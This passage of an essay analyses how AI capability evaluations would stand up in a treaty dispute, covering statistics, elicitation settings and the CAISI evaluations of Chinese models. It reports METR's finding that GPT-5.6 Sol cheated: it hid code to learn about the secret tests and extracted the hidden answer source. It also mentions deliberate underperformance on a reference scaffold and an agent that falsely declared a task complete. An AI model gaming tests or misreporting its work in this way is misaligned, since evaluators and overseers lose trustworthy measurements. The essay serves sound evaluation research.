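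The evaluator could reply that the treaty bans models that solve half of *these* 40 tasks, so how the model would do on other tasks does not matter. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, separates benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because its only source of uncertainty is variation between attempts. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

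The evaluator is right on the literal wording of the invented treaty. But states would presumably sign such a treaty because they feared cyberattacks in general, and a state that relies on that purpose can claim the wider interval. A careful drafter would specify which kind of accuracy the limit refers to.

Running more attempts at the same tasks does not remove the uncertainty about tasks. Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of a model's average score as

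(τ² + σ²) / M

where M is the number of tasks, τ² measures how much the model's true success rate differs from task to task, and σ² is the average uncertainty in each task's measured success rate. Only σ² shrinks with more attempts. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each and got an average score of 48.25%. The correct standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off, was 7.3 points. Treating all 400 attempts as if they were separate tasks gave 2.5 points. The correct calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 63%, and the mistaken one gives 43% to 53%. An evaluator in the treaty case who claimed the precision of 200 independent results, from five attempts at 40 tasks, would be making the same mistake.

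Even the correct calculation assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a common pool. If a dozen of the 40 tasks involve the same kind of software flaw, a model that can exploit the flaw passes all twelve, and the Wilson interval is too narrow. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. An accused state could make this objection only if it knew how the evaluator chose the tasks.

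Two sets of tasks with the same label, such as "expert" or "beginner", may not be equally hard. Using data from 22 language models on a benchmark of difficult science questions, Keller and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the estimated difficulty of each question for the models and the difficulty its writer had assigned. Their method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but relies on more assumptions, which a state could dispute.

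Variation between attempts is smaller, but it can still decide a close case. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated a 500-task test ten times with identical settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and scaffold. Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words did not remove the variation. Such variation usually shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a 40-task test would vary about three and a half times as much.

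### Reporting the best of ten setups

Suppose the evaluator tries ten combinations of prompt, tools and scaffold on the same 40 tasks, instead of the single setup used so far, and reports the highest score. The model's true success rate is 45% with every combination, so it complies.

Suppose an evaluator scores a model on 40 tasks under each of ten setups and reports the highest score. If the model's true success rate is 45% under every setup, each score has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 7.9 points. If the ten errors are independent, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 12 points, above the true rate, so the evaluator would expect to report about 57%. A single setup has about a 32% chance of reaching 20 solved tasks by luck, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 98%.

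In practice the errors would not be independent, because all ten setups face the same tasks. If the 40 tasks happen to be easy for this model, all ten scores rise together, and choosing the highest adds nothing to that error. If the correlation between the errors of any two setups were 0.75, choosing the best would inflate the score by about 6 points instead of 12, to 51%, which would still reach the limit. A state could estimate the inflation from how closely the ten scores in the evaluator's records moved together, so it needs the scores of the nine discarded setups as well as the chosen one.

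An evaluator can inflate the result much more by counting a task as solved if any setup solved it. With ten setups and five attempts each, the model needs just one success in 50 attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would then solve about 64% of the tasks, compared with about 10% if it had five attempts.

Trying ten setups is not improper in itself, because elicitation consists of trying different setups. One of the ten may be better, as retained reasoning was for GPT-6 Astra, and its score then reflects an ability that the other nine failed to bring out. The original 40 tasks can't distinguish a real improvement from a lucky choice. New tasks can, because a better setup keeps its advantage on them while a lucky one falls back towards 45%.

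### The cost of separate tuning tasks

This is why a tuning set is kept separate from the evaluation set. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks for first experiments, a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks and an evaluation set of the remaining 20–30%. The evaluator should also record which settings it tried and which it discarded. The guide builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST, the American institute's parent body, so a state contesting an American finding could hold the evaluator to standards that its own parent body helped to write.

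Using 70–80% of a 40-task test for tuning leaves only eight to twelve tasks for evaluation. If the model solves six of ten evaluation tasks, the Wilson interval runs from about 31% to 83%, which is compatible with almost any verdict. The model would have to solve nine before the whole interval was above 50%. An evaluator who followed the guide strictly would therefore struggle to prove a breach with 40 tasks, while one who ignored it would get a more precise score but could be accused of selection.

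The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the number of tasks in the tuning set usually matters more than the set's share of the total. An evaluator who expected a dispute could reverse the proportions, tuning on ten tasks and reporting on thirty. The model would then have to solve 21 of the 30 for the interval's lower bound to exceed 50%. It would be better to tune on similar public tasks and keep all 40 secret ones for the final score. The settings might then suit the secret tasks less well, but this would usually lower the score, so the accused state would have no reason to object.

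An evaluation set can also be used only once. If the evaluator sees a disappointing score, returns to the tuning set and then tests again on the same evaluation tasks, it is using those tasks to choose a setup.

### When the model cheats

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit group that measures the abilities of AI models, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's usual horizon is for tasks that a model completes half the time, whereas the British figures given earlier were for 80%. All three estimates came from the same runs:

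| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

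If a treaty set its limit at 24 hours, the model would comply on the first estimate and be in breach on the other two. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even for the lowest estimate, the upper end of the interval was eight times the lower end. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, where the upper end was less than five times the lower.

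METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. An evaluator under a treaty could likewise support a verdict with evidence beyond the disputed test. But an accused state would be unlikely to accept a breach inferred from a trend, and METR's judgment was in the developer's favour. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

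An accused state would normally want cheating counted as failure. In a cyber test, the evaluator could reasonably reply that a model that breaks out of its test environment to read the solution has done some hacking, which is the ability being tested. But this success shows that the model could exploit a flaw in the evaluator's own software, not that it could have broken into the target, so it should not count as solving the task. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the state could ask whether the instructions clearly ruled out the shortcut.

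### Missing runs and wrong marks

Tests also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a machine crash or a lost connection. Li and colleagues counted every such error as a failed attempt. This favours the accused state, though how much depends on the counting rule. Under any-of-5 scoring, a crash does not affect the result if another attempt succeeds. If all five attempts must succeed, a single crash means the model fails the task.

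The evaluator could instead drop the broken tasks or impute their scores, which means estimating what the model would have scored. Suppose the model solved 18 of the 40 tasks and another six broke down on every attempt. Counting the six as failures gives 45%, and the model complies. Dropping them gives 18 out of 34, or 53%, and the model is in breach. Imputing them at the model's success rate on the other tasks also gives 53%, because it assumes the missing tasks were as easy as the rest. They may well have been harder, since long and complicated tasks have more opportunities to break down. METR's experience with discarded attempts supports this, because the tasks it lost included the informative long ones.

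The evaluator can test how much the missing tasks matter by scoring them first as all failed and then as all solved. In this example the total ranges from 18 to 24, so the verdict depends on the missing tasks, and the sensible course is to repair the machines and run the six tasks again.

Mistakes in grading can also raise a score. Li and colleagues used a grader that compared the final state of a database with the correct one. They took 79,853 attempts that had failed this check, from 12 models, and tested how many would have passed weaker checks. A grader that required only a tidy final message and no outstanding question would have passed about 85% of them. One that also required some change to the system and no explicit error at the end would have passed about 67%.

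Under any-of-k scoring, small grading errors build up over repeated attempts as they do over repeated submissions. Suppose a model can solve 17 of the 40 tasks and cannot solve the other 23. A grader that wrongly passes 3% of failed attempts would pass 14% of the impossible tasks at least once in five tries. That would add about three tasks to the score and bring a compliant model to the limit of 20. The network advises evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample. For a verdict based on any-of-5 scoring, that sample should include plenty of failed attempts.

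When graders award points instead of a pass or fail, the evaluator must choose a pass mark. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, moving the mark from 0.75 to anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80 left the ranking of models on consistent success largely the same, with a correlation of at least 0.89. At 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74. A stable ranking offers limited reassurance in a treaty dispute, because whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its score, and lowering the pass mark can raise every model's score without changing the ranking.

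## Which test settings are the right ones for judging a threshold?

The model may have the ability even if the more generous settings are unrealistic, as an accused state will want to argue. The state might object that nobody uses the model with a scaffold that took the evaluator months to build, 50 million tokens per attempt and the safeguards switched off.

### Successes prove more than failures

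A model that breaks into a test computer and reads out a long secret string has shown that it can do so under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a model with the skill may have run out of tokens, misread the instructions or refused. Ten failures under the state's preferred settings therefore do not disprove a capability shown by one success under the evaluator's, and the state cannot win its challenge just by arguing that the evaluator tried too hard.

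The accused state has to show that the success was not genuine, or that the agreement does not cover the conditions that produced it. Leaked answers, grading errors and luck can all produce false successes. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines treat very uneven scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, as a warning sign. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but not a long secret string.

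An accused state should reject a rule in the same guidelines that lets an evaluator count some failed runs as successes. It applies to failures METR calls "spurious", which have an easy, general fix and don't reflect a real limit on ability, as when a bug cuts off the instructions. The evaluator may instead repair the fault and run the task again, or patch it and let the model continue. Counting the run as a success does little harm when a developer is deciding how careful to be, but in a verdict it would charge the state with something that no one saw the model do.

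Safety margins raise a similar problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes this passage and argues that developers should add a buffer for what better elicitation would find. That is sensible for a company deciding on safeguards. But if the model in the invented treaty solved 18 tasks and the evaluator added three as a buffer, the state could fairly reply that 18 is below the limit of 20.

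### Three readings of a threshold

The limit in the invented treaty could refer to any of three things:

- **Ceiling reading:** what the model can do at all, with any budget, tools and expert help.
- **Affordability reading:** what it can do at a cost that some relevant actor, such as a criminal group, could pay.
- **Ordinary-use reading:** what it does for its usual users, with normal settings and safeguards on.

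An objection that succeeds under one reading may fail under another.

| Objection | Ceiling | Affordability | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget was far above normal | Fails | Succeeds if no relevant actor could pay | Succeeds |
| The evaluator switched off safeguards | Fails | Succeeds if no relevant actor could remove them | Succeeds |
| The evaluator trained the model further | Succeeds if the training taught the ability | Also succeeds if no relevant actor could do the training | Usually succeeds |
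| The scaffold or hints supplied part of the solution | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The tools were better than the developer's own | Fails | Succeeds if no relevant actor could get them | Succeeds if users lack them |

### "Nobody would spend that"

For cyber tasks, the objection that testing costs too much usually fails. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, so the treaty's 200 attempts would cost about $2,000. Even if every attempt cost as much as AISI's most expensive one, which was under $60, the total would be less than $12,000. Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns cost from under $1 for easier tasks to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

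An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. Irregular therefore proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds one time in five costs $50 per success, and one that succeeds one time in fifty costs $500. Neither sum would deter a criminal who expected to profit from breaking into a company.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, describes hostile groups of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This description concerns attacks on an organisation, not misuse of a model, but it gives a sense of what a well-funded group can pay. At AISI's average price, €1 million would buy roughly 100,000 attempts.

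The objection gets stronger as tasks get longer. AISI estimates that a model needs billions of tokens to do work that would take a person a week. At $60 for 50 million tokens, five billion would cost $6,000, and fifty such attempts would cost $300,000. The group in the Code could afford that, though a lone hacker could not. These costs are extrapolated, since AISI's runs in that study stopped at 50 million tokens, and prices differ between models.

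An attacker has to pay for tokens, and somebody has to build the scaffold, although reusing a published one costs almost nothing. Failed attempts on a real network may also alert its defenders, whereas a test machine usually lets a model try again without consequences. An accused state would probably do better to argue that an attacker could not make fifty attempts unnoticed than that nobody could pay for them.

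The affordability reading also depends on who counts as a relevant actor. A rival government may fear the accused state's own intelligence service more than any criminal. If the agreement is meant to cover that danger, cost rules out few test settings, and the affordability reading comes close to the ceiling reading.

### Safeguards and further training

Many models refuse to help with hacking, and METR counts these refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do that training, so a state that released one can't rely on its refusals to contest a verdict. Refusals are a better objection for a closed model, because an outsider would have to find a way past the safeguards or steal the files. The objection still fails if the concern is use by a government that could obtain an unrestricted copy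 from the developer.

Some agreements might allow a model above the threshold if it has safeguards. The evaluator would then have to test the model's ability with safeguards off and, separately, test whether the safeguards hold. The Code follows this approach. Its definition of a model includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, and companies that sign it must also test their safeguards against attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get past them). A state could rely on its safeguards as a defence in the second test, but it could not object to the evaluator switching them off for the first.

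Further training is a harder case, because enough of it could teach a model the ability that the threshold forbids. There is legal precedent for counting some of it. NIST's draft guidance on misuse quotes the definition in Executive Order 14110, a US order since revoked. That definition covered models that exhibit "or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, but it is difficult to decide what "easily" means.

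METR's test for a spurious failure offers a way to decide what training to allow a model before it is tested. The fix must need relatively little training data and work on nearly all other kinds of task. Teaching a model to follow instructions and use a command line meets both conditions, and METR recommends at least this much training. Training it on detailed accounts of attacks like those in the test does not meet both conditions.

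The evaluator could check how much its training contributes by giving the same training to a weaker model that everyone accepts is below the threshold. If the weaker model then passes, the training probably supplied much of the ability. This would be a small extension of METR's recommendation to run the whole procedure on a reference model to see whether the score is reasonable.

### Scaffolds, hints and better tools

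The same check works for a scaffold. If a much weaker model scores nearly as well with it, the scaffold accounts for much of the score. The evaluator can also try the scaffold on unfamiliar tasks, which revealed the problem with the hand-built scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR distinguishes hints that help on tasks in general from hints that help on only one task. An evaluator may tell the model the date or how its tools work. Telling it that the login page is the weak point gives away part of the answer, and a model that needed this hint has a real limitation.

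Some fixes fall between the two. METR's example is a browsing tool that fails to display some websites correctly, where each site needs its own repair. Its guidelines allow the evaluator to make such repairs either during the final test or beforehand, using separate tasks. An accused state should insist that they be made beforehand, because a repair made during the final test is help designed for a particular secret task.

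The evaluator's use of better tools is a weaker ground for complaint. A state may object that its own developer never got such a high score, but the developer may not have tried very hard. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts, scaffolds and tools. For Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry was "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done the work without publishing it, but a government can't use unpublished work to show that the evaluator's methods were excessive.

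Any-of-5 scoring also looks less extreme in this comparison, since OpenAI reported any-of-12 scoring on cyber tasks and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber evaluations.

If an evaluator gave the model secret hacking software that only a few governments have, the result would show what those governments could do with the model, but much less about what criminals could do with it.

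### How hard should evaluators push?

METR makes the fullest case for strong elicitation. Users of a widely released model will try many approaches, and some may train it further, so an evaluator who tries only one approach will miss what they find. Someone may also have adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to hide, which matters especially when a government has a reason to want a low score. Developers who sign the EU Code must use elicitation that is at least state of the art. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, which also supports strong elicitation.

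The argument for realistic settings is that an evaluator with no limit on effort may eventually get almost any model over the threshold. The verdict would then depend on how much money and time the evaluator had, and two states with equally capable models could receive different verdicts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says elicitation does not always mean finding a model's upper limit, and can mean only reaching a level that suits the purpose of the test. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to justify their protocol by the kind of user it represents. They treat results at large budgets as evidence about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets as evidence about how accessible an ability is to everyone else.

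These positions differ less than they seem to. METR aims for the capability that "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" could reach, which is less than the ceiling reading demands. The Code requires developers to match both the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage and the model's expected conditions of use. METR (2025) likewise combines state-of-the-art elicitation, validity outside the test and safety margins in an example framework for developers.

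For an agreement about misuse, the affordability reading seems the best choice. Under the ceiling reading, evaluators have no obvious place to stop, and under the ordinary-use reading, a state can comply by releasing a dangerous model with cautious default settings. But the affordability reading works only if the agreement specifies whose budget counts. If the threshold concerns a model's ability to automate AI research, the relevant actor is the developer, which can spend far more than a criminal group.

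### What to fix in advance

The states could prevent many disputes by agreeing on test settings, not just a numerical limit, before anyone tests a model. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are below the most advanced, sets its thresholds as benchmark scores but says that evaluations "may use chain-of-thought, consensus@k, etc. where appropriate". Chain-of-thought means letting the model reason step by step, and consensus@k means taking its most common answer from k attempts. A company can leave these choices open because it is judging itself, but two rival states would argue over them.

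A budget cap has to limit both the tokens in each attempt and the number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with dividing them among ten shorter attempts and counting a success if any attempt succeeded. Dividing them raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, and by about 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. A cap on total tokens alone would therefore let the evaluator choose the more damaging split. On a 40-task test, a gain like the one on Humanity's Last Exam would add between seven and eight tasks, nearly enough to decide the invented case.

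The states would also need to agree on the scoring rule, on how to treat safeguards, further training and feedback on answers, and on a reference scaffold, including whether the model keeps its reasoning between moves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants both proper elicitation and consistent protocols across models, but these can conflict because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The International Network's solution is to keep the scoring identical and let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A treaty could allow each model its own prompts, within the same budget and with the same time for tuning.

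Evaluators can also make the budget easier to dispute by recording how many tokens each successful attempt used. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an account of the joint exercise on Models E and F, simulates lower limits by counting a success only if the attempt finished within the limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for cyber attack and defence, does the same with limits in dollars. If the evaluator in the treaty case supplied these records, the accused state could recalculate the score at any smaller budget without running a new test.

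A recalculated score is a good estimate of what the same attempts would have achieved with an earlier cut-off. It may not be a good estimate of what the model could do if it planned for a smaller budget, because a model that knows it has fewer tokens may work differently. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) shows how badly models can manage a budget. It gave agents 5 million tokens each, and some improved substantially when the researchers stopped cutting them off at the limit. Another agent declared its task complete after answering 49 items out of millions, with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

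Fixed settings also carry a risk, because a developer who knows the reference scaffold could train a model to do badly with it and well with others. One remedy would be to judge breaches only under the agreed protocol, but require the states to consult and review the protocol if a model scores much higher under stronger elicitation. The evaluator could then keep looking for hidden ability without accusing a state under rules it never accepted.

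### When fixed settings grow old

A token cap that looks generous when states sign an agreement may soon be too small. In the joint exercise, the vast majority of the two models' successes took fewer than 2.5 million tokens, and the success rate began to level off after about 150,000, so negotiators might have chosen 2.5 million as a comfortable limit. But in AISI's later work, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks was about seven times as long at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million, so a test under the old cap would miss most of the improvement.

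The best way to use a budget also differs between older and newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on all five benchmarks, newer models generally gained less from splitting a budget among ten attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did better with a single long attempt. A rule requiring many short attempts might therefore measure an older model well but underestimate a newer one.

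The states could agree on a method for choosing the cap instead of a fixed number. AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success. At small budgets, few attempts succeed, so each success costs more. At very large ones, the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. This method suits the affordability reading, but a model may still solve more tasks with a larger budget.

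Alternatively, the evaluator could raise the token budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when the gain from the last doubling of the budget works out to less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the 71 cyber tasks, no model had slowed to that rate by 50 million tokens, so the states would also need a spending limit, or the test might never end.

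A cap set in money would partly adjust itself, since a fixed sum buys more tokens when prices fall. It would also more closely reflect what an attacker can afford. But providers charge different prices for the same open-weight model, and the developer of a closed model sets its own price, so the agreement would have to specify whose prices apply.

Any revision to the test settings can also put a compliant model in breach, even though the model hasn't changed. A state would have good reason to object if the evaluator raised the cap after seeing a score just below the limit. Scheduled reviews would help, with advance notice of new settings and retests of older models under them. The states could then see how much of a higher score came from the new settings and how much from a better model. They would still have to decide whether a model that passed under the old settings may stay in use, which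 is especially awkward for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

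## What happened when American and British institutes judged Chinese models?

In the closest real cases, nobody had agreed on test settings in advance. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the American institute, then called CAISI, published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Its British counterpart, AISI, worked with it on the latest evaluation and also published its own comparison. No treaty applied, and neither institute accused China of breaking a rule. Their main claim was that the Chinese models were some months behind the American ones.

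This reverses the invented dispute, because a company whose model supposedly lags would argue that the evaluator got too little performance out of it, not too much. The cases still show how much two government institutes disclosed without being obliged to, and how far an outsider can check a finding using what they published.

### The first American reports

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates" and called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) also included the word "adversary". Critics could quote Lutnick's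 remarks to dismiss the scores as propaganda.

The institute also chooses which results to publish. A writer in Just Security who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, and that the results then languished inside the government.

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The scores in CAISI's own table look more favourable. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on one cyber benchmark and the same on the other. It scored about 7 points higher on both mathematics sets and beat GPT-5 on one of them. Because CAISI published the scores, readers can judge for themselves whether the improvement was modest.

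### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months behind or two?

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its findings on 1 May. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek had chosen different tests, so both could be reporting their scores honestly.

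To turn many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from a record of which models had solved which tasks, covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It then put the abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

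These are its scores for V4 Pro and two of the American models, as percentages.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 (imputed) |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
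| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| **Overall rating** | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of success and Opus 4.6 a 76% chance.

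V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on every science and mathematics benchmark except one, where it trailed by a single point. Almost all of its deficit comes from the top three rows, which carry half the weight among these nine benchmarks. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. Giving science more weight could produce a shorter lag from the same scores.

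The formula also assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. A model that is better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics and much worse at abstract puzzles does not fit that assumption well, and a single rating does not show the difference. CAISI gives V4 Pro's rating as 800 ± 28, but that margin covers only statistical error in the fit, not any error from the choice of benchmarks or weights.

The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to check because CAISI's table of scores by benchmark leaves GPT-5 out. CAISI's December page on Kimi K2 Thinking includes GPT-5, and it shares four benchmarks with the table. V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all four, by 3 points on GPQA, 4 on SMT, 5 on OTIS-AIME and 11 on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI may have changed its settings in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable. If they are roughly comparable, though, the claim that V4 Pro performs like GPT-5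 has to rest on the other benchmarks, and an outsider would need GPT-5's scores on those to check it.

Even a perfectly measured lag would not settle a treaty case, because a model eight months behind the frontier may still be above a fixed limit that the frontier passed a year ago.

### Which of the tests were private?

The widest gaps between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 came from two tests, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. A complaint circulated online that only the American government could run them, but this is true only of PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles that CAISI drew from a platform at Arizona State University, and CAISI has since described it as public.

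The other non-public benchmark was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government. A limited number of outside parties may have seen its tasks. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also suggests that V4 Pro did worse in private testing generally, although seven of the nine benchmarks were not held out.

The complaint is partly justified because nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, and CAISI chose the 285 puzzles and their test conditions. But using public puzzles did not bias the test against DeepSeek, since contamination would only have raised V4 Pro's score.

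CAISI says it committed to its overall suite before seeing the results. If so, that answers the charge that it picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly, but readers have to trust CAISI on this, because it published neither the date of the commitment nor the list of tests it had committed to. The chart that includes this statement also shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside those from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI therefore selected half of the chart by result, even if it calculated the eight-month lag from the whole suite.

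By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its suite and added ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, without giving a reason in its report on the next model. The change may be harmless, but a commitment that covers a single report does little to prevent the suite from changing between reports.

CAISI's cyber score for V4 Pro has a different weakness. The 32% is imputed, meaning CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and used the formula to estimate the model's results on the rest. This is better than assuming that the missing puzzles were of average difficulty, since the other models' results show which puzzles are hard. But it depends on the same puzzles being hard for V4 Pro. CAISI does not say how many puzzles V4 Pro attempted, and its later report gives a margin of error for every other score on this benchmark but not for this one. A state accused on an imputed score could ask the evaluator to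 run the remaining puzzles, and the evaluator would have no good reason to refuse.

The Decoder also objected to the trend in CAISI's chart, which it read as a widening gap. It contrasted the chart with an index from Artificial Analysis, a private company that compares models, in which the gap has stayed roughly constant. CAISI's text describes a lead of roughly eight months and does not call it widening. These accounts need not conflict, because when progress speeds up, a gap can grow in points while staying the same in months.

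### What CAISI disclosed about GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the most complete account of method in the series. CAISI found that Z.ai's model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, about six months older, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, about four months older. CAISI disclosed the following about how it tested the model:

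- **Copy of the model.** CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not alter the model during the test.
- **Number format.** It used the FP8 version, which stores the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 and so needs less memory, because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to users.
- **Settings.** It followed the developer's recommendations for context length, randomness, reasoning and the system prompt.
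- **Scaffold.** It used a standard agent from Inspect, an open-source testing toolkit, and for ExploitBench a version tuned to match that benchmark's official one.
- **Budgets.** Each attempt could use 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. On ExploitBench the model could send 300 messages.
- **Prompt.** For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.
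- **Check against the developer.** It reproduced Z.ai's own results on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics set, to rule out configuration errors and serious damage from the FP8 format.
- **Safeguards.** It switched off the external filters on three American models and left every model's trained-in refusals active.

CAISI's budgets are in weighted tokens, so they would have to be converted before being compared with the 50 million tokens that AISI has allowed. CAISI counts each token the model writes in full, each distinct token it reads at 23%, and all the tokens it reads, including repeats, at a further 2%. A model that wrote 400,000 tokens and read 18.5 million, of which 1 million were distinct, would use 1 million weighted tokens.

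CAISI's disclosure about the mathematics prompt matters because 5–10% would be two to four tasks on the invented 40-task test. But CAISI does not say whether the other models got the same prompt. Its mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro match those it had published in May, before GLM-5.2 existed, which suggests that it reused the older runs and gave the special prompt only to GLM-5.2. Giving each model the prompt that suits it is defensible, but CAISI reports no search for better prompts for the others.

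Reproducing the developer's results is reassuring about scores on short-answer tests such as GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, and AIME, where answers are whole numbers. But an error that slightly weakens each step might barely affect those scores and still ruin a long hacking attempt, so the check is less reassuring about the cyber scores.

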